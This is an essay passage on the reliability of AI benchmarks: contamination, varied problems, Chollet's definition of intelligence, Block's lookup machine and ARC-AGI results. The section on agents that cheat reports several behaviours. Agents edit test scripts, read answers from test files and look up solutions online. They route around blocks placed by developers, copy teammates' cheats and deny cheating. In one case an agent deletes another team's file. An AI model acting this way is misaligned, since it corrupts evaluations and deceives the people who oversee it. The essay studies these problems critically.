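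A direct way to check is to write new questions of the same kind. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write more than 1,000 new problems without help from an LLM, and matched them to the old ones in difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the original questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization, although the relationship was loose. The leading models of the time lost very little accuracy.

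Bean and colleagues also think contamination probably explains part of the rise in GSM8K scores. They add that a benchmark can become a less reliable measure of ability even if no answers leak. If hundreds of teams keep whichever training methods raise their scores on a benchmark, they will end up with methods that suit that benchmark in particular.

### The same problem with new wording or numbers

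A system that has learned a method should cope when the details change. Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by using templates to generate 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different names and numbers. Most models did worse when the numbers changed, and much worse when a problem included an irrelevant remark, with accuracy falling by up to 65%. In a problem about counting the kiwis somebody picked over three days, some models subtracted five kiwis that were described as a bit smaller than average.

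Gulati, Miranda and colleagues applied the idea to much harder problems in *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025). They collected 522 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and wrote programs to change the variables and constants in 100 of them. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 percentage points less on the variations, a drop of nearly half.

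Solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find online, so this drop probably reflects both memorization and trouble adapting a method. Either way, the original score overstated the model's ability. But o1-preview still solved more than a fifth of the changed problems, while many students who enter the competition solve none, so memorization alone doesn't explain what the model could do.

We can also infer little from these results about the best models of late 2026. Memorization can't explain the Navier–Stokes proof described above, because there was no solution to memorize. But even without contamination, the wording of a new problem could still confuse a model.

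### Agents that cheat

Agents can get a good score in ways that a model answering exam questions can't, because they act on a computer and the test often runs on the same machine. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduces a coding benchmark to study this. The agent gets a folder with the problem, some test cases and the script that checks its program. The agent can write a real solution, write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers, or edit the script so that everything passes.

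Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for satisfying a task's scoring rule while defeating the task's purpose. The term comes from AI training. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that unless developers design training tasks carefully, reinforcement learning can lead a model to any solution that earns a high reward, including ones they never intended.

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank is uncertain, but noise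 could not plausibly explain the gap between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan counts other bad behavior besides tricking a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is a bad way to do the job, even though a simple check of free space would have passed it. Because the count includes cases like this, we can't read 62.8% as the share of Gemini 3.8 Flash's other benchmark results that are bogus.

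Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode measured that kind of inflation more directly in *Every Model Cheats* (2026). Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks, in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but an audit of every run found that only 26.1% of attempts were honest solutions, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. Some agents looked up published solutions online, and others read the flag from the test's own files. The numbers work out to one attempt per model, task and prompt, which is too few to score individual models reliably but enough to show a large problem overall.

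Earlier audits had found much less. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, another hacking benchmark, NIST identified three cases of GPT-5 using a solution it had found online, one case for o3, and none for other models, including Claude Opus 4. The gap could be partly due to newer models being better at finding answers, and partly due to differences in the tasks and in what the agents could access. Asking models whether they cheated also provides little evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks and found that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it.

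Cheating also spreads between agents that work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. In the first round, before agents had seen any teammate's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% did. The first-round agents had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which some might take as permission to cheat, so the 33% doesn't show how often agents would cheat without being told this. The jump to 94% is more worrying for testing, because one agent's loophole can spread to the whole team, and adding agents won't average the error away.

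An agent that cheats on a benchmark may still be capable. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a case that Anthropic found in March 2026 involving BrowseComp, which tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them. This arguably took more skill than answering the questions, but it was not the skill the score was supposed to measure.

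### Which faults better tests have fixed

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that these faults belong to particular tests and that better tests will fix them. This is largely true of contamination. Testers can write fresh questions, as Zhang and colleagues did, or use a held-out test, whose items developers never see. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason. Outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, and developers can still tune to the published scores, but the method works, and anyone with the money can repeat it. Similarly, testers can use templates to change the numbers in a question wherever a program can calculate the new answer.

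Cheating is harder to fix because agents can respond to a fix by finding other ways to cheat. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and four cheated more than before. The agents also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's own software. MIRI reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents likewise tried other commands to get around the block.

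In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues found that hidden test cases barely improved the detection of cheating on coding tasks. The benchmark set aside 30% of each problem's cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents. One difficulty is that a program can fail a hidden case because of an honest bug. A language model that read the agent's work and judged whether it had cheated was highly effective when the cheating was clear-cut.

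*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting loopholes in the tasks of Terminal Bench, a command-line benchmark, so that software can tell when an agent uses one. This reliably measures how willing an agent is to cheat, but it can't reveal the loopholes nobody has thought of, which are the ones that spoil real scores. New benchmarks keep having unforeseen loopholes. MIRI quotes a finding by the evaluation group METR that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test.

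Even when a test can't be made harder to cheat on, models can become less likely to cheat. On Gray Swan's tracker, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and the lowest cheating rate was zero. If the best models keep cheating less, cheating may become a minor source of error in their scores, though someone will still have to check each new model.

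A benchmark can have private questions, reworded versions and no cheating and still not test a fair sample of tasks, because it measures only what its makers chose to include.

### Whether evaluation needs a theory first

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that every score depends on a theory of what capability is, and that testers should state theirs. A question in a broad exam may call for factual recall, language skill and several kinds of reasoning, so if a model's score rises, it isn't clear which of these has improved.

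Reporting a simple percentage implies the theory that psychologists call classical test theory:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

Here $\phi$ is the observed score, $\theta$ is the true score, and $\epsilon$ is random error that averages out to zero. This assumption about error is fairly reasonable for a person who is sometimes tired or careless. Jo and Wilson say it fails for AI, because wording, settings and context shift a model's results systematically. If one team writes all the questions in a similar style, a model that performs badly on that style will lose marks throughout the test, and adding more such questions won't cancel the error.

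Item response theory, which is common in school testing, accounts for how hard each question is. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is $\sigma(\theta - b)$, where $\theta$ is now the test-taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A system with ability 1 would have an 88% chance on an easy question with difficulty −1, and a 27% chance on a hard one with difficulty 2. Other theories replace the single ability with a set of skills. For example, a system needs both addition and subtraction to solve 3 + 4 − 1, unless it guesses correctly.

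Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, such as finding a rhyming word or spotting sarcasm, with several wordings of each, and analyzed the results using four theories. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks, but its estimated ability under item response theory was higher on the task with harder questions. Two of the theories split performance into skills. One attributed poor answers about films to weak social reasoning. The other also allowed for a lack of world knowledge, and its estimates of the models' social reasoning were markedly higher.

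This supports their main point, since a claim like "the model is bad at social reasoning" can depend on an unstated assumption. Theory mattered less for ranking the models, because simple percentages and item response theory mostly put them in the same order. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is better may therefore lose little by ignoring the theory. Jo and Wilson accept quick, rough benchmarks for engineering, but object when people reuse the scores to make claims about general ability.

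The field may never agree on a theory of intelligence, so it is hard to justify requiring one before testing for AGI. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, warns that without a clear notion of intelligence, evaluation splits into separate programs whose results don't build on one another. But Nguyen also doubts that anyone will find a universal definition, and describes intelligence as several properties that vary by degree, including learning, reasoning and efficiency.

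People built useful thermometers long before they understood what temperature was, and improved them by comparing one with another and with fixed points such as the melting point of ice. AI testers have no fixed point as dependable as these, but they can compare theories by their predictions. If a system has strong social reasoning according to a theory, it should do well on social tasks that weren't used to make that estimate.

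## The difference between having a skill and being able to learn one

François Chollet's objection to benchmarks would apply even to a test with private questions and no cheating. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that a system can be excellent at a fixed task without being intelligent, because its developers can supply the skill. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system's skill at a task comes from what its makers built in (its priors), what it met in training (its experience), and its own ability to generalize from these.
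2. At any fixed task, developers can raise the skill by adding priors or experience, without improving the ability to generalize.
3. So skill at a fixed task doesn't show how well a system generalizes.
4. Intelligence is how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill at new tasks.
5. So skill at a fixed task doesn't show intelligence.

Chollet describes adding priors or experience as "buying" skill. A chatbot made of hand-written if/else rules has all its skill built in. A hash table, which retrieves a stored answer for each input, can get all its skill from experience if it stores enough examples. A real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, while a professional's 20,000 hours of practice equal a little over two years of nonstop play.

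OpenAI Five is a less clear-cut case than the hash table. Dota 2 has far too many possible situations to store, so the system must have generalized to some extent. Premise 2 is strictly true only of tasks small enough to cover completely. For larger tasks, it holds in a weaker form, in that more training lets a poor generalizer catch up with a good one.

Premise 4 is a definition, and people can reasonably reject it. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that the ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is one manifestation of it. A retired doctor who learns slowly but still makes brilliant diagnoses seems intelligent too. But step 3 doesn't depend on the definition, and it alone makes it hard to infer from a benchmark how a system would handle something new.

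### Chollet's formula

Chollet also gives the definition in mathematical form. With some subscripts removed, it is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks $T$ that we care about. For each task, $\theta_T$ is the skill level we require and $\omega_T$ is how much we value reaching it. A curriculum $C$ is one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and $\Pr(C)$ is its probability.

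The other three terms compare amounts of information. $S$ is the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and $K(S)$ is its length in bits. $K(S \mid x)$ is the number of bits needed to produce $S$ if you already have $x$.

- **Generalization difficulty** is $GD = K(S \mid S_{\text{train}})/K(S)$, where $S_{\text{train}}$ is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. It measures how far the test goes beyond the training. If the best program for the training situations also solves the test, $GD$ is zero.
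- **Priors** are $P = 1 - K(S \mid \text{initial system})/K(S)$, the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- **Experience**, $E$, is the relevant information in the training data, also as a share of $K(S)$. Chollet counts only what is new to the system at each moment. A system that fails to absorb a lesson has to see it again, and it counts again, so $E$ can exceed 1.

Suppose the task is a new card game, the required skill is winning 90% of games, and the shortest program that plays this well is 1,000 bits long. Two systems both start with 200 of those bits, such as the ability to count, so $P = 0.2$. System A absorbs everything the first time and needs 800 bits of experience, so $E = 0.8$. System B has to see everything ten times, so $E = 8$. If the generalization difficulty is 0.5 for both and the game has a weight of 1, their scores are

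$$I_A = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 0.8} = 0.45, \qquad I_B = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.2 + 8} \approx 0.055$$

Both systems win 90% of their games, so they would score the same on a benchmark, but A scores about eight times higher on Chollet's measure. If B's developers had instead trained it on every situation in the test, $GD$ would be zero, and so would B's score, however well it played.

With $P = 1$, $E = 0$ and the same generalization difficulty, a system with the solution built in scores 0.45, the same as A. It scores lower than A only when the average includes games that nobody prepared it for. So the formula needs a scope that developers can't anticipate. If a tester picks familiar tasks, a system that learns nothing could get a high score.

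### Levels of generalization

Chollet sorts systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New cases of a known task | A classifier that sorts new photos of cats and dogs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide family of related tasks | A robot that can make coffee in any stranger's kitchen |
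| Extreme | New tasks with only abstract similarities to earlier ones | People |

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. A chess program may never have been given a certain position, but its developers knew it would have to handle new positions and designed it accordingly. A stricter test uses tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, because otherwise the score could reflect the developers' foresight.

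In 2019, Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems fell short of broad generalization. LLMs have made that judgment harder to defend, because people use them every day for tasks their developers didn't specifically plan for. They have also made it harder to check, because their training data covers much of the web and may include something very similar to a task their developers never thought of.

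Chollet ties generality to the range of things people can do, and his scale has no fifth level for succeeding at every possible task. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, covers every computable environment.

### A machine that only looks up its replies

The most extreme way to give a machine a skill comes from a thought experiment that the AI pioneer John McCarthy mentioned in 1956. The philosopher Ned Block worked it out fully in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to refute the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Maudlin's look-up table, described earlier, is the same idea.

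The philosopher Ned Block imagines a huge team of programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores these conversations. When a judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that start with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine searches for conversations that start with A, B and C, and so on. The machine would pass any one-hour Turing test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster."

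Block attributes all the intelligence to the machine's programmers. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but we can't tell from them how well he plays. In Block's view, if programmers instead gave an AI general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

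Block concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system. If the machine is even logically possible, no amount of sensible conversation guarantees intelligence. Conversation can still be strong evidence of intelligence, but how strong depends partly on whether such a machine could actually exist.

Block considers an estimate of $10^{1500}$ sensible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated how long a physically possible machine could keep up a conversation. Speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so every extra second multiplies the storage required by about 100,000. Even if the machine could store one bit in every Planck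 volume, a space about $10^{-35}$ meters across, a machine built to last more than about 27 seconds would be too big to fetch its replies in time. With a more realistic density and a radius of one mile, it could last 5.6 seconds.

Passing a long Turing test therefore rules out pure lookup in practice. We could also include the machine's size in the definition of intelligence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) does something like this by dividing the logarithm of the number of inputs a system handles by the bits it stores. A table covering every 100-word conversation would need $10^{400}$ entries, so it would score practically zero. Block answers such proposals by arguing that any condition on how a system gets its replies concedes his point. That is fair, but the concession is small, because a tester can find out how big a system is without understanding how it works.

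### What this leaves open for real systems

Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out a mixture of memory and shortcuts. Block suggests a machine with relatively few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" like that of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by responding to keywords. Such a machine wouldn't have to be perfect, since people also misread sentences and get bored. The usual worry about LLMs is that they are a much better version of this machine.

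Language models can't be look-up tables of everything they were trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random strings of bits, which contain no patterns to learn. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues report that one such model was trained on 7 terabytes of text, about two thousand times as much, and text can't be compressed nearly that far.

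When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized until they reached their capacity and then began to learn general patterns. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a similar result for modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. A network first memorized the answers, then learned a general method, and finally got rid of the memorized answers. A general method can answer questions whose answers were never memorized. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, so it has no answer for 13 × 12.

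These results show that training can produce general methods and that limited memory encourages this, but not that a model uses a general method for any particular task. The drops in accuracy when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the numbers in math problems suggest that many models used a mixture of general methods and memorization. Sensible behavior is better evidence of a general method when the task has more possible variations than the system could have stored, and when testers choose the variations themselves.

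### Measuring priors and experience

A practical objection to Chollet's definition is that nobody can calculate the score. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, which are uncomputable. It also depends on a system's priors, which in a trained network are spread over billions of parameters. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying priors is impractical.

Morris and colleagues show that approximation is sometimes possible. Their method compares how much a model and a larger reference model can compress the same text. If the model compresses it more than the reference model does, it has probably memorized something specific to that text. This separates memory from skill better than checking whether a model can repeat a sentence, because a model that correctly gives the value of $2^{100}$ may have memorized it or worked it out. But Chollet's formula needs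 the shortest program for a whole skill, such as playing a card game well, and nobody knows how to find that.

Chollet avoids having to measure priors and experience by controlling them. The tester states what knowledge a task assumes, uses only basic ideas that people and machines can share (such as counting and simple geometry), gives only a few examples, and hides the test tasks. If this works, the better learner scores higher, and no calculation is needed. The ARC-AGI puzzles follow this plan.

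Developers can still give a system more experience by generating training examples. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that the winners of a 2025 contest on these puzzles needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples. Outsiders could count those examples, but they can't do the same for a commercial model whose training data is secret, so a claim that such a model learns efficiently is hard to confirm or refute.

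### Whether training is like evolution or like childhood

A child might hear 100 million words by their early teens, while the model in the example from Morris and colleagues trained on 15 trillion tokens. The model looks like a much less efficient learner, but this comparison leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the child's brain. Perhaps we should compare an LLM's training with evolution, and a child's learning with what the trained model picks up from a few examples in a conversation.

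A partial reply in Chollet's paper is that evolution passes on information at a very low rate. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or less than a gigabyte, and it has to describe the whole body. It can't contain chemistry or French, whereas an LLM's training data contains a lot of both.

This weakens the analogy but doesn't settle where to start counting. The formula counts the information in a system's starting state against it, however long that state took to produce. If we start with the finished LLM, its training becomes part of its priors, and it may then learn some new tasks from very few examples.

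Both starting points are legitimate, but they measure different things. Starting before training measures how efficient the training method is, which matters to people who think AI needs a new design. Starting after training measures how well the finished system can adapt, which is more relevant to deciding whether it is an AGI. A model could do badly by one comparison and well by the other, so the 15 trillion training tokens don't by themselves show that it can't adapt.

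### Why not just measure results?

Most users don't care how much practice a system needed. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays should buy the most accurate program, even if another learned from a thousandth of the data. Chollet agrees that task performance is the right measure when the aim is to get a particular task done. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests, says that automating most economically valuable work is a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence.

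That reply is convincing for a single task. For an AI meant to do most jobs, its strength depends on how often the work changes. If developers can train a system for nearly every job in advance, it could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI while learning inefficiently. If jobs constantly involve new tools, new colleagues and problems nobody has written about, a system that learns slowly will keep failing in ways that more preparation can't fully prevent. Learning efficiency would then affect the results users care about, and a long enough test of real work should reveal that effect.

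Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, make a more general case for dropping intelligence as the target. They distinguish three assumptions behind intelligence tests: that a system should do well across many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability (stability), and that a real property called intelligence explains success (realism). They keep only generality, which they define as expected performance over a distribution of tasks $Q$:

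$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$, from 0 to 1. They point out that models with higher ARC-AGI scores in 2025 did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the chatbot reply they prefer. This is weak evidence against measuring intelligence, because people may prefer a reply for its tone or formatting, and there is no reason solving ARC-AGI's puzzles should make a model more likable.

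Dhar and colleagues also imagine three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot for the whole range of sports and succeeds. Another trains a robot for only two, and it fails at the third. The last engineer looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single version suits all three sports. But the conclusion is built into the example. In people, strength and coordination help in most sports, so a general factor can be useful even if it doesn't explain everything.

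They then add a measure of how consistently a model performs as tasks get harder, since two models with the same average can fail at very different levels of difficulty. The measure is $1/S$, where $S$ is the spread of a model's successes over those levels. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder scores about 0.11, while one that stops at difficulty 1 scores about 3.5. This makes the weaker model look 32 times as general, so the measure is useful only alongside the average.

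Their strongest argument is that we don't need to assume a hidden property if we can already learn what we want to know from performance across many tasks. They also calculate that averaging over $n$ independent tasks shrinks the estimate's error by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. But this only holds for tasks drawn from $Q$, and somebody has to choose $Q$. If it contains only familiar kinds of task, developers can get a high generality score in the way Chollet describes, and systems A and B from the card-game example would get equal scores. If $Q$ includes tasks that are new to everyone, with only a few examples to learn from, then measuring generality requires much the same tests as measuring Chollet's kind of intelligence.

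## How the ARC-AGI tests of unfamiliar problems were solved

The ARC-AGI benchmarks, which François Chollet began in 2019, are an attempt to build such a test. For about five years, the results were among the strongest evidence that LLMs couldn't learn anything really new. LLMs kept improving on other benchmarks while failing puzzles that take an ordinary person half a minute. By December 2026, LLM-based systems had solved or nearly solved all three versions. They may have acquired the ability to learn, or their developers may have trained them on very similar puzzles. The puzzles may also never have been a good test of general intelligence.

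### Colored grids and games without instructions

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 version, has a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. In an easy puzzle, the inputs might show green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with gaps. In the outputs, the area inside every closed outline is yellow. The solver needs the ideas of inside and outside, but no facts about the world. The next puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing this one doesn't help. A language model usually gets the grids as rows of numbers, with one number for each color.

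ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the first version, but its puzzles take more steps of reasoning. A puzzle might combine several rules, or use shapes as symbols whose meaning the solver has to infer. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds to solve one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

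ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can use up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, clicks on any cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

One public game, ls20, takes place in a small maze. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a switch in the maze that changes an icon on the far side of the screen. A new player has to find out which shape the keys move, where the walls are, and that stepping on the switch had an effect before they can start to work out what the icon is for. The first level takes a person about ten actions. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

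The designers tried to leave players with nothing to recognize. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games differed, the team looked for a single program that could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Finding one suggested the games were too similar. After the easy first level, random play was supposed to succeed no more than once in 10,000 tries.

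ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, published 25 of the games and withheld 110. It uses 55 of these, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk that the games leak to the companies. It reserves the other 55, the fully private set, for a yearly contest in which entries run offline. The private games are harder than the public ones and designed to be unlike them, so a score means little unless we know which set it comes from.

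### The scoring rule

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people who were also playing for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions. An agent that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. In official runs, ARC Prize saves money by stopping an agent at five times the human baseline, so the last agent would score zero. The cap of 115% keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from inflating the result. Reasoning and other internal computation don't count as actions, so an agent can reason at any length without lowering its score.

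Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score, the second for 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many actions as a person on every level scores lower, at 25%.

A game's score also can't exceed the combined weight of the levels the agent completes. Even an agent that outplays people on the first three levels gets at most 40% if it fails the fourth. The benchmark score is the average of the scores for all games.

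An agent can get a perfect score without matching people on every level, because extra credit on some levels can make up for taking more actions on others. For example, an agent that scores 115% on the first four levels can take almost 20% more actions than a person on the fifth and still get 100% for the game.

The average person also scores below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. Squaring also lowers slow players' scores more than the cap lets fast players' scores rise. If three people finish a level in 8, 10 and 20 actions, the baseline is 10 and their scores are 115%, 100% and 25%, for an average of 80%. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. When ARC Prize says that people can solve every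 game, it means that at least two of the ten testers solved each one.

### From 2019 to December 2026

In the early years, no LLM came close to solving the ARC-AGI tests. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. Scaling LLMs did little to improve their results. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the base models of March 2026, which answer without intermediate reasoning, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019.

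ARC Prize (2024) launched a larger contest to test whether AGI needs new ideas. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, short of the 85% needed for the grand prize. One breakthrough that year was test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters using a puzzle's examples before answering.

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). OpenAI had trained this version on the public training puzzles, so the format was not new to it. But many contest entrants had also trained their systems on those puzzles and scored much lower.

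Scores on ARC-AGI-2 stayed low for about a year. IntuitionLabs reports that no system on the public leaderboard had passed 5% in early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 later scored 17.6%, and in December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes how the startup Poetiq then scored 75% on the public puzzles by running GPT-5.2 with its own prompts and code.

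Contest entries were further behind because they must run offline on limited hardware, which rules out large commercial models. The best entry of 2025 scored 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and cost $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). A year later, four teams passed 85%. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, Faisal reports.

Models solved ARC-AGI-3 faster. When it launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on the semi-private games. The next releases also stayed below 1%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's memory features. The table adds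 the results that ARC Prize released on December 4 for the newest models.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
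| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal, whose article doesn't name the game set. The table lists them as semi-private because ARC Prize's policy is to keep public-game scores off its official leaderboard.

Contest entries also got better at ARC-AGI-3. The research group Tufa Labs won that part of the 2026 contest by scoring 72.56% on the hidden games, but the grand prize remains unclaimed.

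### What a model can remember between moves

The two harnesses in the table differ in the same way as those in OpenAI's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, described earlier. The standard harness keeps only the model's visible replies, so the model has to include in them anything it will need later. The provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read.

OpenAI argues that the standard harness makes a model work out the game again at every move. OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, as they do in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, so it says a test without this memory understates how well the models perform for customers. GPT-5.6 Sol also produced about a sixth as many tokens on the public games with OpenAI's settings.

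Astra's results support this explanation. With the provider's harness, it scored at least 96.7% on the semi-private games at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low setting, and 35.2% with reasoning turned off. Surprisingly, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

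ARC Prize wants a common harness partly to compare companies fairly. It also worries that the intelligence designers put into a harness can raise the model's score. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and tried them on the rest. Without a harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on both a variant of one game and a second game. A harness from Duke University raised the first score to 97.1% but left the second at 0%.

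That is a good reason to distrust harnesses built for these games, but it hardly applies to the settings OpenAI turned on, which have nothing to do with games. ARC Prize predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that the most general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' models, as step-by-step reasoning had. Since September it has committed to publishing both scores. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and even the best model in the table falls short of that standard.

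Google DeepMind's plan for measuring AGI favors testing a whole system with its built-in tools, provided that people get the same tools. The people who set the ARC-AGI-3 baseline could remember their plans from one move to the next, without having to write down what mattered and forget the rest. The provider's harness is therefore the fairer comparison with people. But the baseline players had no scratch pad and could not run code. When Astra plays in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets it write and run programs, ARC Prize treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

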